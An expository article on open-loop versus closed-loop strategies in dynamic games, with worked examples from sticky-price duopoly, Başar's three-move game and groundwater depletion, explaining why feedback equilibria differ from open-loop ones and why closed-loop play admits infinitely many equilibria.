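# Open-loop and closed-loop strategies in dynamic games, and how signaling complicates equilibrium

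## What are open-loop and closed-loop strategies?

A dynamic game is a game in which several players act over several dates and earlier actions change the later situation, as when firms compete in the same market for years or a missile pursues a fighter aircraft. A strategy specifies what a player will do at every date, and theorists classify strategies by the information they use. An open-loop strategy fixes the whole course of action at the start, while a closed-loop strategy is a rule that responds to what the player observes along the way. The terms come from engineering. A heater on a timer is open-loop, while a heater with a thermostat is closed-loop because the temperature it produces affects when it switches on or off.

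### Two firms and a slow price

Consider two firms that sell the same good. At each date each firm picks an output, q1 or q2, and the price moves gradually towards the level at which buyers take everything on offer. Fershtman and Kamien (1987) studied this market with two firms, and Cellini and Lambertini (2004), in *Dynamic Oligopoly with Sticky Prices*, extended the analysis to any number. Both models run in continuous time, but a version with separate dates and round numbers is easier to check by hand. Let the price that clears the market be 12 − q1 − q2, and let the actual price p close half the gap to it at each date:

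p(t+1) = p(t) + ½ × [12 − q1(t) − q2(t) − p(t)]

If the price is 6 and each firm makes 3 units, the clearing price is also 6 and the price doesn't change. If firm 1 makes 5 units instead, the clearing price drops to 4 and the price at the next date is 5. At each date, a firm that makes q units at price p earns a profit of q × (p − q/2), which is revenue minus a production cost of q²/2. At a price of 6 and an output of 3, the profit is 13.5.

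Besides its players and dates, a dynamic game has a state: the quantities that summarise the current situation and, with future actions and shocks, determine what follows. In this market the price alone is the state. The general form of the price equation, the state equation, is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u1(t), u2(t), w(t))

where x is the state, u1 and u2 are the players' actions, and w is a random shock, such as a cold winter that lifts demand for fuel. The price equation above is the special case without a shock. Each player also has a cost to minimise, usually a sum of terms over the dates. Profit is a cost with the sign reversed.

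The information structure specifies what each player knows at each date, and changing it changes the game even if the market stays the same. Starr (1969), in the Harvard technical report *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, worked with two extremes, in which either every player measures the state perfectly throughout or no player measures it at all. Starr also listed cases in between, including noisy measurements, measurements at intervals, and players who see only part of the state. Researchers still study some of these cases. For example, S K, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, derived equilibrium equations for games in which each player observes only some of the others.

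### Strategies as functions

Given an information structure, a strategy is a function from what the player knows to what the player does. This definition clearly separates the classes of strategy. In the table, γ is player i's strategy, x(1) is the starting state, and the examples are rules that firm 2 might follow when the price starts at 6.

| Strategy | Action of player i at date t | Example for firm 2 | Firm 2's output if the price slips to 5 |
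|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | γ(t, x(1)) | Make 3 at every date | 3 |
| Feedback | γ(t, x(t)) | Make half the current price | 2.5 |
| Closed-loop with memory | γ(t, x(1), x(2), …, x(t)) | Make 3 while the price has always been 6, otherwise 12 for ever | 12 |

A feedback strategy, which many economists call a Markov strategy, is a closed-loop strategy that uses only the date and the current state. Lacker (2018) notes in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* that engineers sometimes call Markov strategies "feedback perfect state" and strategies that use the whole past "closed loop perfect state".

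As long as firm 1 also makes 3, the price stays at 6 and firm 2 makes 3 at every date under all of these rules, so an onlooker could not tell which one firm 2 is following. The rules lead to different output only when something pushes the price off 6, for example when firm 1 makes 5 units for one date. Firm 1 therefore has to know firm 2's rule, not just its past output, to work out whether making 5 would be profitable. Under the feedback rule, firm 1 gets an added benefit from the extra output because firm 2 cuts back when the price falls. This is why open-loop and feedback play generally lead to different equilibria even when nobody hides anything.

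### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the one-shot version of the market, the price jumps straight to 12 − q1 − q2. Firm 1 then earns q1 × (12 − q2 − 1.5 × q1), which is largest at q1 = (12 − q2)/3. By symmetry, firm 2 earns the most at q2 = (12 − q1)/3. Both conditions hold when each firm makes 3. The price is then 6 and each firm earns 13.5, while a firm that moves alone to 2 or 4 earns only 12.

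Neither firm can gain by leaving the equilibrium on its own, but both would do better if they each made 2.4 and earned 14.4. Either firm could then earn 15.36 by switching to 3.2 while the other stayed at 2.4, so the better outcome won't last unless something enforces it. For this reason, Starr warned against calling a Nash solution "optimal".

In a dynamic game, the definition of Nash equilibrium applies to whole strategies, which allows equilibria that rest on empty threats. Suppose both firms follow the memory rule from the table, with no last date and a price that cannot fall below zero. A firm that deviates can do well for a date or two, while the price is still slow to fall, but the price then sinks to zero and stays there. If the firms are patient, the later losses outweigh the early gain, so neither deviates and the pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium. Yet neither firm would want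 to carry out the threat. At a price of zero, making 12 units loses 72 at every date, and a firm could avoid that loss by making nothing.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out. It is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain best replies after every history, even unexpected ones. Open-loop equilibria usually fail this test even without threats, because a plan chosen for the original price path is no longer optimal once something moves the price off that path. Cellini and Lambertini describe closed-loop equilibria, like feedback ones, as subgame perfect. That is too strong for closed-loop play in general, since a rule that depends on the starting state can also include a threat. Başar (2026), in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, gives a two-stage game with a family of closed-loop equilibria and identifies only one of them as subgame perfect.

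### Two uses of the word "open-loop"

In games without randomness, an open-loop strategy is by convention a function of the date and the starting state, as in Bressan's (2011) tutorial *Noncooperative Differential Games*. In games with random shocks, many mathematicians use the term more broadly. In Carmona's (2020) *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory*, an open-loop strategy may depend on every shock so far. Lacker describes it as a function of the noises instead of the states. A less confusing name is "shock-adapted open-loop strategy", meaning a plan that may respond to outside random shocks or private signals but not to anything another player's actions can change.

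Suppose the price is 6, both firms are making 3, and a cold winter raises the next price to 7. A firm with a fixed plan still makes 3. A firm with the shock-adapted plan "3 plus half of any shock" makes 3.5, and so does a firm that follows the feedback rule "half the current price". Now suppose there is no shock, but firm 1 cuts its output from 3 to 1, which raises the clearing price to 8 and the next price to 7. The feedback firm again makes 3.5, but the shock-adapted firm makes 3 because its plan responds only to shocks.

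Shock-adapted open-loop strategies can react to all the randomness in the game, so confusing the two meanings of "open-loop" can lead to the mistaken conclusion that no open-loop strategy responds to events. It can also lead people to underestimate how much information the shock-adapted kind requires. A firm using such a strategy must observe the shock itself or be able to work it out, because a firm that sees only a price of 7 cannot tell whether a cold winter or a rival's cutback caused it.

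A subtler mistake is to treat a shock-adapted equilibrium as a feedback equilibrium because its formula looks like one. In Carmona's example, banks lend to and borrow from each other while random shocks hit their reserves. In the open-loop equilibrium, each bank borrows in proportion to the gap between the average bank's reserves and its own. This rule depends on the current state, but it does not give a closed-loop equilibrium. If the other banks applied it to whatever reserves they saw, they would react to a bank's deviation in ways the open-loop calculation leaves out, and a bank could gain by deviating. The closed-loop equilibrium has the same form with a different coefficient.

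### One player as a benchmark

With a single decision maker and no noise, the best open-loop and closed-loop strategies have the same cost. Suppose x starts at 6 and moves by x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) for two dates, and the cost is u(1)² + u(2)² + x(3)². The best fixed plan is to play −2 twice, which takes x from 6 to 4 to 2 and costs 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The best feedback rule is to play −x/3 at the first date and −x/2 at the second, which produces the same moves and the same cost. Starr points out that a lone controller can find the feedback rule by solving for the best fixed plan from every possible starting point.

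With noise, the fixed plan and the feedback rule no longer have the same cost. Suppose a shock of +2 or −2, equally likely, hits x after the first move, so that x(2) is 6 or 2. The best fixed plan is still to play −2 twice, but x now ends at 4 or 0, and the average cost rises to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. The feedback rule plays −3 from 6 and −1 from 2, for an average cost of 14. A shock-adapted plan that sets the second move to −2 minus half the shock makes the same moves and also costs 14.

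So for one player, the shock-adapted plan and the feedback rule describe the same behaviour, because only the shocks and the player's own actions, which the player knows, move the state. In a game, the state also moves when another player deviates, and the plan and the rule then describe different behaviour.

Most known exact solutions are for the LQG setting, a common one that combines linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The example above would fit this setting if its shock were Gaussian. If the variance were still 4, the best rules and the average costs would not change.

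LQG problems stay tractable even when the controller cannot see the state exactly, because the Kalman filter can estimate it. The filter predicts the state, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement, going further when the measurement is more reliable relative to the prediction. Suppose the prediction for x(2) is 4 with variance 4, and a gauge whose error also has variance 4 reads 6. The variances are equal, so the new estimate is halfway between, at 5. Applying the ordinary feedback rule to this estimate gives the best action, −5/2. When several players hold different measurements, this method may fail, because an action may also affect what the others infer, which is called signaling.

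### From pursuit to markets

In 1954, Rufus Isaacs began the study of differential games, which are dynamic games in continuous time. According to Starr, the early work was mostly about pursuit and evasion, where one player tries to minimise a quantity that the other tries to maximise. Starr wanted to model economic competition, where interests conflict only in part. In one of Starr's examples, tenants in adjoining flats each want to be warm at low cost, while heat leaks through the wall they share. Nonzero-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss, were already familiar from one-shot examples such as the prisoners' dilemma. Başar counts the two papers that Starr and Yu-Chi Ho published in 1969 among the three that started the study of nonzero-sum differential games.

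Starr and Ho's main finding was that open-loop and closed-loop equilibria generally differ when players' interests are not exactly opposed. They differ because the closed-loop calculation has an extra term for how rivals respond to a change in the state. This term multiplies the change in the rivals' actions by the effect of those actions on the player's own cost. With one player, the term is zero because there are no rivals. It is also zero in a two-player zero-sum game, because the rival has already chosen the action that maximizes the player's cost, so a small change in that action has no first-order effect on the cost. In most other games the term is not zero.

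The zero-sum result has conditions. *More Information is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the linear-quadratic case, in which a unique open-loop equilibrium and a unique feedback equilibrium follow the same path if both exist, but a unique feedback equilibrium can exist where a unique open-loop one does not. The paper also proves a local version, covering only small deviations, for a broad class of zero-sum games with nonlinear dynamics.

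Starr left games with noisy measurements for later, judging that the general nonzero-sum case "seems beyond the present state-of-the-art".

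## Why do the two lead to different equilibria when nothing is hidden?

Open-loop and feedback equilibria differ because rivals who follow feedback rules react when the state changes. A game with three moves, no noise and no hidden costs is enough to show this.

### A game with three moves

Başar's two-stage game has two players, U and V, who both want to bring a number x close to zero without much effort. Both players move x at the first date, but only U moves it at the second:

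x1 = x0 + u0 + v0

x2 = x1 + u1

U minimises x2² + u1² + u0², and V minimises x2² + v0², so each player wants x2, the amount left at the end, to be close to zero without putting in much effort themselves. They are like two neighbours clearing snow from a shared drive, where only U can come back in the afternoon. We set x0 = 28 to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers.

In the open-loop game, each player chooses a complete plan and takes the other's plan as fixed. One more unit of effort at any date then lowers x2 by one unit. At the margin, this saves the player 2 × x2 and costs twice the effort, so every effort must equal x2. The three efforts and x2 add up to 28, so each is 7. For any starting point x0, all three actions are −x0/4, and the costs are 3/16 of x0² for U and 1/8 of x0² for V.

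The feedback game is easiest to solve backwards. At the second date U sees x1 and minimises (x1 + u1)² + u1², which gives u1 = −x1/2 however x1 was reached. Both players know this at the first date, so they can replace x2 with x1/2. U's cost becomes x1²/2 + u0², and V's becomes x1²/4 + v0². U therefore plays −x1/2 and V plays −x1/4. Then x1, x1/2 and x1/4 add up to the starting value of 28, so x1 is 16. For any starting point x0, U plays −2x0/7 at both dates and V plays −x0/7, and their costs are 12/49 and 5/49 of x0². This is the subgame-perfect equilibrium. The game also has other closed-loop equilibria, which the next section covers.

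| | U's first move | V's move | x1 | U's second move | x2 | U's cost | V's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | −7 | −7 | 14 | −7 | 7 | 147 | 98 |
| Feedback | −8 | −4 | 16 | −8 | 8 | 192 | 80 |

V does less in the feedback game because U will make up part of any shortfall. Suppose V eases off from its open-loop action of −7 to −6. If U sticks to a fixed plan of −7 at both dates, the extra unit stays until the end, x2 rises from 7 to 8, and V's cost goes up from 98 to 100. If U instead follows the rule −x1/2 at the second date, U removes half of the extra unit, x2 rises only to 7.5, and V's cost falls to 92.25. As a result, U works harder at both dates than in the open-loop game.

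U's second move is half of x1 in both equilibria, and V moves only once, before there is anything new to see. The only change is that U can now observe x1, yet this changes V's incentives. S K and colleagues build this into their method by including the observer's later decisions in the observed player's optimisation problem.

Being able to observe x1 leaves U 45 worse off here. U would do better if it could commit to not reacting. Başar and Zhu (2011) point out in *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* that more information can never hurt when all players share one cost function or when the game is zero-sum, but that it can hurt in other games. They recall two one-shot games with uncertainty in which one player gets better information. In one, both players' average costs fall. In the other, a duopoly, the better-informed firm gains and its rival loses.

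In the three-move game the feedback equilibrium is also worse for the two players together, with a total cost of 272, compared with 245 in the open-loop equilibrium. Neither equilibrium is efficient, because if U and V agreed to minimise their total cost, every effort would be 8, x2 would be 4, and the total would be 224.

### An extra term in the shadow price

Control theorists describe the same effect with a shadow price, which measures how much a player's remaining cost rises when the state rises slightly. A player chooses an action by weighing the cost of effort against the shadow price of the state that the action changes.

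In the open-loop game, one more unit of x1 adds one unit to x2, which raises V's cost by 2 × 7 = 14 at the margin. V's effort e has marginal cost 2e, so V chooses 7. In the feedback game, one more unit of x1 directly raises V's cost by 2 × 8 = 16, but U responds by pushing x down an extra half unit, which saves V ½ × 16 = 8. V's shadow price is therefore only 16 − 8 = 8, and V chooses 4. U's shadow price has no such correction because V never moves again, so it is 16 and U's first effort is 8.

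Starr gives the general formula in continuous time. Write L_i for player i's cost per unit of time, f for the rate at which the state changes, and λ_i for player i's shadow price. The Hamiltonian, H_i = L_i + λ_i × f, adds up what an action costs now and what it costs later through the state. In both kinds of equilibrium, each player picks the action that minimises their own Hamiltonian at every moment. Only the equation for the shadow price differs:

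Open-loop: dλ_i/dt = −∂H_i/∂x

Feedback: dλ_i/dt = −∂H_i/∂x − Σ (∂H_i/∂u_j) × (∂ψ_j/∂x), summed over all rivals j

u_j is rival j's action, and ψ_j is the rule that rival j follows. ∂H_i/∂u_j is the effect of the rival's action on player i, and ∂ψ_j/∂x is the slope of the rival's rule, or how strongly the rival reacts to the state. In the three-move game these two derivatives were 16 and −½. The effect is usually not zero, because the rival chose the action to suit its own costs, not player i's. The slope is zero in an open-loop game because a fixed plan doesn't react to the state.

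The formula has a discrete-time counterpart. Gupta and colleagues write a player's feedback problem as the open-loop problem with added constraints that require each rival's later actions to follow that rival's rule. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the player's cost would change if the rival's action changed slightly. In the three-move game, V's multiplier for U's rule is 16, and multiplying it by the slope of −½ gives the correction of −8.

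The extra term also makes feedback equilibria harder to compute. Solving for an open-loop equilibrium requires finding only one path for the state and the shadow prices, but the slope of a feedback rule depends on what the rival would do at nearby states that the game never reaches. Starr therefore obtains partial differential equations for the feedback case, while ordinary ones are enough for the open-loop case. *Further properties of nonzero-sum differential games* (Starr and Ho, 1969) illustrates the same difficulty with small multistage games. In a nonzero-sum game, solving for the best plan from every starting point no longer gives the best rule, because it leaves out the rivals' reactions.

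### The Riccati equations side by side

In a linear-quadratic game the extra term takes a simple form. Suppose the state is a single number with dx/dt = ax + u1 + u2, and player i minimises the total over time of ½(qx² + u_i²). Each player's shadow price is then proportional to the state, λ_i = S_i × x, and the equilibrium action is u_i = −S_i × x. The problem reduces to finding the numbers S1 and S2. They satisfy Riccati equations, which are differential equations with products and squares of the unknowns. For player 1, Starr's general equations become:

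Open-loop: dS1/dt = −2a × S1 − q + S1² + S1 × S2

Feedback: dS1/dt = −2a × S1 − q + S1² + 2 × S1 × S2

The closed-loop equation differs from the open-loop one only in having an extra S1 × S2 term, the product of the rival's effect on player 1 and the slope of the rival's rule. Without a rival, S2 is zero and both equations reduce to the Riccati equation for a single controller.

In a game with no last date, S1 and S2 settle at constant values, so the right-hand sides are zero. Suppose the players are identical, with a = −½ and q = 10. The open-loop condition is 2S² + S = 10, which gives S = 2. The feedback condition is 3S² + S = 10, which gives S = 5/3. As in the three-move game, each player does less under feedback because the other will do part of the work. The state shrinks at the rate ½ + 2S, so starting from x = 6, each player's total cost is 36 × (10 + S²) / (4 × (½ + 2S)). This is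 28 in the open-loop equilibrium and 30 in the feedback equilibrium.

Başar and Zhu call the ratio of equilibrium costs under two information structures the "price of information". In this example it is 30/28, or about 1.07. For a class of one-dimensional linear-quadratic games with many players, they show that the ratio lies between √2/2 and √2, or roughly 0.71 and 1.41. They also note that an open-loop equilibrium is not necessarily worse than a feedback one.

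When the state has several components, S1 and S2 are matrices. Sun and Yong (2016), in *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, show that the matrices for the closed-loop equilibrium satisfy symmetric Riccati equations, while those for the open-loop equilibrium generally do not. Under feedback, ½ × S × x² (or its matrix version) is the player's remaining cost from every state, so S is the matrix of that cost's second derivatives, which is always symmetric. Under open-loop play, S only converts the state into a shadow price along the equilibrium path. The one-dimensional example shows this difference. At x = 6, ½ × S × x² is 30 for the feedback equilibrium, which is the correct cost. For the open-loop equilibrium it is 36, but the cost is 28.

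Starr's full equations also allow a player's cost to include the rival's effort, as when a neighbour's snow blower is noisy. The weight on the rival's effort appears in the feedback equation but not in the open-loop one. A player who faces a rival with a fixed plan can't change how hard the rival works, so the noise affects the player's cost but not the player's choices.

### Two firms and a sticky price, continued

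Feedback makes V do less in the three-move game, but it makes firms produce more in the sticky-price market because each firm gains when its rival cuts back. This is the market from the previous section, with a clearing price of 12 − q1 − q2 and a profit of q × (p − q/2), but now in continuous time. The price moves towards its clearing level at speed s, and the firms discount future profits at rate ρ. The steady state, where outputs and price stop changing, depends on s and ρ only through the ratio ρ/s. This example uses ρ/s = ½.

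By producing one more unit today, a firm earns p − q, the price minus the marginal production cost, but it also lowers later prices. It raises output until this gain equals the loss from lower later prices. If the rival follows a fixed plan, the price drop fades at speed s, and the loss is q/(1 + ½). If the rival follows a feedback rule, it cuts output when the price falls, so the drop fades faster and the firm loses less. The feedback rule in this example is q = 5p/6 − 2/3, and its slope of 5/6 adds to the denominator, making the loss q/(1 + ½ + 5/6). Setting p − q equal to each loss, with p = 12 − 2q, gives an output of 3.27 under open-loop play and 3.5 under feedback.

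| Steady state | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot market | 3 | 6 | 13.50 |
| Open-loop | 3.27 | 5.45 | 12.50 |
| Feedback | 3.50 | 5.00 | 11.38 |
| Closed-loop, as Cellini and Lambertini compute it | 3.53 | 4.94 | 11.21 |

Even the open-loop firms produce more than they would in the one-shot equilibrium, called the static Cournot equilibrium, because they sell the extra output at today's price and the price falls only later. Cellini and Lambertini prove that the table's order of outputs and prices holds for any number of firms. In the steady state, firms prefer the open-loop equilibrium to the feedback one, and the feedback one to the closed-loop one. Consumers have the opposite preference because they gain from the larger output and the lower price.

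The closed-loop row rests on a stronger assumption than the others. Cellini and Lambertini assume there that the rival's output rises one for one with the price, which holds the rival's shadow price constant. In the feedback solution the shadow price also rises with the price, so the slope is 5/6 instead of 1. The gap between the closed-loop and feedback rows therefore depends on how one models the rival's reaction, while the gap between the open-loop and feedback rows does not.

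Fershtman and Kamien (1987), in *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, found that as the price adjusts faster, the open-loop price approaches the static Cournot price but the closed-loop price approaches a lower one. The limits differ even though a price that adjusts instantly leaves a one-shot market at every moment. In the example, as ρ/s goes to zero, the open-loop price tends to 6 and the closed-loop price to about 5.24.

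Heston and Hu (2025), in *Technical Note–Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, trace this gap to continuous time. They solved a discrete-time version that includes the original model as a special case and found that its closed-loop equilibrium converges to the static equilibrium as stickiness disappears. If the price moves all the way to its clearing level within each period, the previous price no longer matters, so a firm can't use it to influence its rival. In continuous time, the price always takes some time to adjust, however large s is, and a rival who watches continuously can react during that time.

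Their result settles the case of vanishing stickiness, but the same gap also arises when stickiness doesn't vanish. The steady state depends only on ρ/s, so the prices of 6 and 5.24 also apply to very patient firms whose price adjusts at an ordinary speed and therefore carries over from one moment to the next.

### A shared stock

Feedback play also makes players use up a shared resource faster. Suppose two players draw on 100 units of groundwater that does not regrow. Each player's payoff from extracting c is log c, and each discounts the future at 5% a year.

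In the open-loop equilibrium each player treats the rival's withdrawals as fixed, so a unit left in the ground today will still be there later. The player only has to spread a given amount over time, and takes 2.5 units a year at first and 5% less each year after that. Together the players take 5% of the remaining stock each year, the same as if they maximised their total value.

In the feedback equilibrium each player takes 5% of the remaining stock a year, so together they take 10%. Each player knows that the rival will take 5% a year of anything left in the ground, which discourages saving as much as adding five percentage points to the discount rate would. After ten years about 61 units remain under open-loop play and about 37 under feedback.

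*Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* generalises this to games in which doubling the state and all the actions doubles the rate at which the state changes, and in which the feedback rules are linear in the state. The feedback equilibrium of such a game follows the same path as an open-loop equilibrium of a game that is identical except for a constant shift in the discount rate. In the groundwater example, the shift is five percentage points. For games of resource depletion, this implies that open-loop players conserve more than feedback players.

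The correspondence can also work in the other direction. Under certain assumptions, one can solve for an open-loop equilibrium, which is usually easier, and use it to construct a feedback equilibrium of a modified game. But the doubling condition limits the result. It fails, for instance, when a fish stock's growth slows as the population becomes crowded.

### When the two coincide

The extra term is a product, so it disappears if either factor is zero for every rival. The slope is zero if the equilibrium actions don't depend on the state. For example, suppose two factories dump waste into a lake, where it stays forever. Each factory gains 10u − u²/2 a year from dumping u units and loses 0.5 a year for every unit in the lake, with a discount rate of 10%. One more unit of waste adds 0.5/0.1 = 5 to a factory's total discounted loss, however dirty the lake already is. The marginal gain from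 dumping is 10 − u, so each factory dumps 5 units a year from any starting point. This plan is also a feedback rule that ignores the state, and the open-loop equilibrium is a feedback equilibrium too. If the damage grew with the square of the waste, the factories would dump less as the lake became dirtier, and the extra term would no longer be zero.

Cellini and Lambertini point to several classes of games in which open-loop equilibria are subgame perfect. Jennifer Reinganum described a class in 1982 in which open-loop and closed-loop equilibria coincide. Chaim Fershtman identified further classes in 1987, in which the open-loop equilibrium is a feedback equilibrium whose rules ignore the state, as in the lake example. Fershtman called this a "degenerated" feedback equilibrium.

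The other factor, the effect of the rival's action on the player's cost, is zero when the rival's choice already minimises that cost, because a small change in the action then makes no first-order difference. This always happens when the players share one cost function. It also happens in Başar's game if V's cost includes U's second effort, so that V minimises x2² + v0² + u1². U's second move then minimises what remains of both players' costs, and V no longer gains by leaving work for U. From x0 = 28, every move in the feedback equilibrium is −7, as in the open-loop game.

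In many games neither factor is exactly zero, and the practical question is how far apart the two equilibria are. *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player controls only their own state but cares about the others' states, as drivers sharing a road do. It shows that the open-loop equilibrium of such a game solves the Riccati equations of an auxiliary game with altered costs. Comparing the two games gives conditions under which the open-loop and feedback equilibria coincide, and an upper bound on the gap when they don't. The bound depends on how strongly each player's cost depends on the other players' states.

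Two-player zero-sum games also lack the extra term, but they may still have no open-loop equilibrium. Suppose V moves first, choosing v0 to maximise x2² + u1² − γ × v0², and U moves second, choosing u1 to minimise it, with x1 = 6 + v0 and x2 = x1 + u1. If γ = 2, V plays 2 and U plays −4 in both the open-loop and closed-loop equilibria, so x goes from 6 to 8 to 4.

If γ = ¾, effort reduces V's payoff by less, and only the feedback equilibrium survives. V plays 12, U answers with −9, and V's payoff is 54. If U were committed to −9, V could switch to −12 and get 198, and a larger push in that direction would give V even more. V's payoff has no upper limit against any fixed plan of U's, so no open-loop equilibrium exists. The feedback rule keeps V's push finite because U reacts to it. If V switched to −12, U would play 3, bringing x back towards zero and leaving V with −90.

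Outside linear-quadratic games, the results need stronger conditions. Gupta and colleagues review one such condition, strong uniqueness, which means that each player's equilibrium strategy is the only best reply to the other's. If a zero-sum game has a strongly unique feedback equilibrium and an open-loop equilibrium, the open-loop equilibrium is unique and follows the same path. The paths also match if the open-loop equilibrium is strongly unique and a feedback equilibrium exists. For linear-quadratic zero-sum games with random shocks, Sun and Yong prove that shock-adapted open-loop play and closed-loop play lead to the same outcome whenever both equilibria exist.

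Gupta and colleagues prove that a local feedback equilibrium is also a local open-loop equilibrium if it meets the standard second-order conditions for a strict minimum. In the other direction, they prove only that the path of a local open-loop equilibrium meets the first-order conditions for a feedback equilibrium. An engineer who uses the easier open-loop calculation to find a feedback solution therefore still needs to check the result.

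## Why can closed-loop play have infinitely many equilibria?

The three-move game has many closed-loop equilibria besides the feedback one. Without noise, a player who knows the others' strategies can predict the state exactly, so observing it gives the player no new information unless somebody deviates. The player can therefore produce the same behaviour with many different rules, as firm 2 can in the sticky-price market.

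In the feedback equilibrium from x0 = 28, x1 is 16 and U's second move is −8. U could get −8 from the rule "play −x1/2", "play −8" or "play x1 − 24". If V eases off and leaves x1 at 17, the rules give −8.5, −8 and −7. V's best reply depends on which rule U follows, so a different rule can lead to a different equilibrium. Başar calls this informational non-uniqueness.

### Başar's family of equilibria

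Three works published in 1971 claimed that every equilibrium of a linear-quadratic game uses linear rules. Başar's *A Counterexample in Linear-Quadratic Games* (1974) used a two-stage game to show that nonlinear equilibria also exist and that at least one player may do better in them. Başar called the finding "a serious threat to the validity of the existing results" in game theory.

In the three-move game, let U's rule at the second date be

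u1 = −x1/2 + p × (x1² − x1*²)

where p is a constant and x1* is the value of x1 that U predicts from the starting point. The term with p is zero as long as the prediction is right. U needs to remember x0 to compute x1*, so this is a rule with memory.

To find the equilibrium for a given p, take U first. Given V's move, U does best to split what is left equally between its two efforts and x2, so both of U's moves are −x1*/2 and x2 is x1*/2. V looks at what happens if it leaves one more unit. U's rule then changes x2 by ½ + 2p × x1* units, and V's best effort is x2 times this number, or x1*/4 + p × x1*². The efforts before the second date and x1* must add up to 28, which gives

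(7/4) × x1* + p × x1*² = 28

Each p in the table gives a whole-number solution.

| p | U's first move | V's move | x1 | U's second move | x2 | U's cost | V's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3/112 | −14 | +14 | 28 | −14 | 14 | 588 | 392 |
| 0 | −8 | −4 | 16 | −8 | 8 | 192 | 80 |
| 1/56 | −7 | −7 | 14 | −7 | 7 | 147 | 98 |
| 7/144 | −6 | −10 | 12 | −6 | 6 | 108 | 136 |
| 7/32 | −4 | −16 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 48 | 272 |

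With p = 0 this is the feedback equilibrium. With p = 1/56, the slope of U's rule at x1 = 14 is zero, so U does not react to small changes in x1, and every move matches the open-loop equilibrium. With larger values of p, U does less when V leaves more, so V works harder. As p grows, U's cost falls towards zero and V's rises towards 784, the cost of doing all the work alone. With the negative p in the table, U removes two units for each extra unit that V leaves. V then pushes x away from zero, and both players are worse off than in the feedback equilibrium.

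From x0 = 28, any p of at least −7/256 gives an equilibrium. Başar states the range for starting points between −1 and 1, where p can be anywhere between −49/64 and 49/64. At x0 = 1, U's cost is about 0.245 and V's is about 0.102 in the feedback equilibrium. With p = 0.75, U's cost is about 0.169 and V's is about 0.139. U's cost is 3 × x2² in all these equilibria, because each of U's two efforts equals x2 in size. The formula on Başar's 2026 slides leaves out one of the three squares and gives 2 × x2².

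The extra term can also be linear. With the rule −x1/2 + k × (x1 − x1*), the equilibrium condition is (7/4 + k/2) × x1* = 28, so any nonzero value of x1 is an equilibrium outcome for some k. When k = ½, the terms in x1 cancel and U plays −x1*/2 whatever the value of x1, which is the open-loop plan.

The open-loop equilibrium survives when U can observe x1 because U is free to ignore the observation. In *Information Patterns and Nash Equilibria in Extensive Games*, Dubey and Kaneko (1983) proved more generally that every Nash equilibrium remains one if players learn more about each other's moves but no more about chance events. They also found that many new equilibria usually appear.

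*Properties of Nash Solutions of a Two-Stage Nonzero-Sum Game* studies a quadratic game in which both players have dynamic information. It proves that all Nash equilibria have the same costs only if the game is equivalent to a team problem, where the players share one cost function, or to a zero-sum game. In both cases the extra term in the shadow price is zero, so the slope of a rival's rule does not affect a player's choice.

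### The threat behind the extra term

The equilibria with nonzero p depend on threats. When p = 7/144, V plays −10 in equilibrium. If V played only −4, x1 would be 18, U, following its rule, would play only −0.25, and x2 would be 17.75. V's cost would rise from 136 to 331, so V stays at −10.

U would not want to carry out this threat. From x1 = 18, following the rule costs U 315, while playing −9 costs 162. If V expected U to play −9, V could play −4 at a cost of only 97.

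For any p, the extra term adds 2p² × (x1² − x1*²)² to U's remaining cost. The rule is therefore optimal after every x1 only if p is zero, so only that equilibrium is subgame perfect. The others are still Nash equilibria because the extra term adds nothing to U's cost on the path the players follow.

### Selection by noise

Başar's remedy is to add a small random shock to the state at each date. The shocks must be independent over time and have full support, meaning that the state has a positive probability of landing in any region. A value of x1 other than x1* then no longer proves that V deviated, and U will have to act on it.

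Suppose a shock with variance σ² hits x1, and U uses the linear rule with the term k × (x1 − x1*). The term adds 2k²σ² to U's average cost even if V does what U expects. U does better by dropping the term, however small the shock, so k must be zero. If the shock is Gaussian, the remaining rules do not depend on σ², and they remain the selected equilibrium as σ² goes to zero.

The selection is exact, but the incentive behind it can be tiny. If σ² is 0.01 and k is ½, the extra term adds only 0.005 on average to U's total of about 147. The other equilibria remain approximate equilibria of the noisy game, and a player who ignores such small savings might stick with one of them.

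In 1975, Reinhard Selten published a similar idea in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Başar and Selten had submitted their papers to the same journal a month apart. In Selten's version, as Econlib explains, each player thinks there is a small probability that someone's hand will tremble and cause a mistake. An equilibrium that holds up under such mistakes is "perfect". Selten introduced the name "subgame perfect" for the older requirement, which is weaker because every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect but not the other way round. In the three-move game, trembles and shocks both scatter x1, which forces U to choose a sensible answer to every value of x1.

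Noise does not always lead to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, however. In a linear-quadratic game where one player has closed-loop information and the other must fix a plan at the start, shocks still leave a single equilibrium. It isn't subgame perfect, because the player with the fixed plan cannot adjust to the shocks.

Adding noise can also fail to make the equilibrium unique if players see each other's actions. Başar (1978) found a unique equilibrium in a noisy game when each player learns the other's observation one step later, but not when each also learns the other's past actions. A player's strategy can then include a term that is zero unless the rival's action departs from its expected value. Noise in the state never triggers this term, so the player can again make a threat without having to carry it out in equilibrium.

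A game with no last date can have infinitely many equilibria even without memory. In *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, Bressan and Nguyen (2016) found that such games generally have either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and discounted, and the state is one-dimensional. Backward calculation solves the three-move game because it can start from the last move, but these games have no last move.

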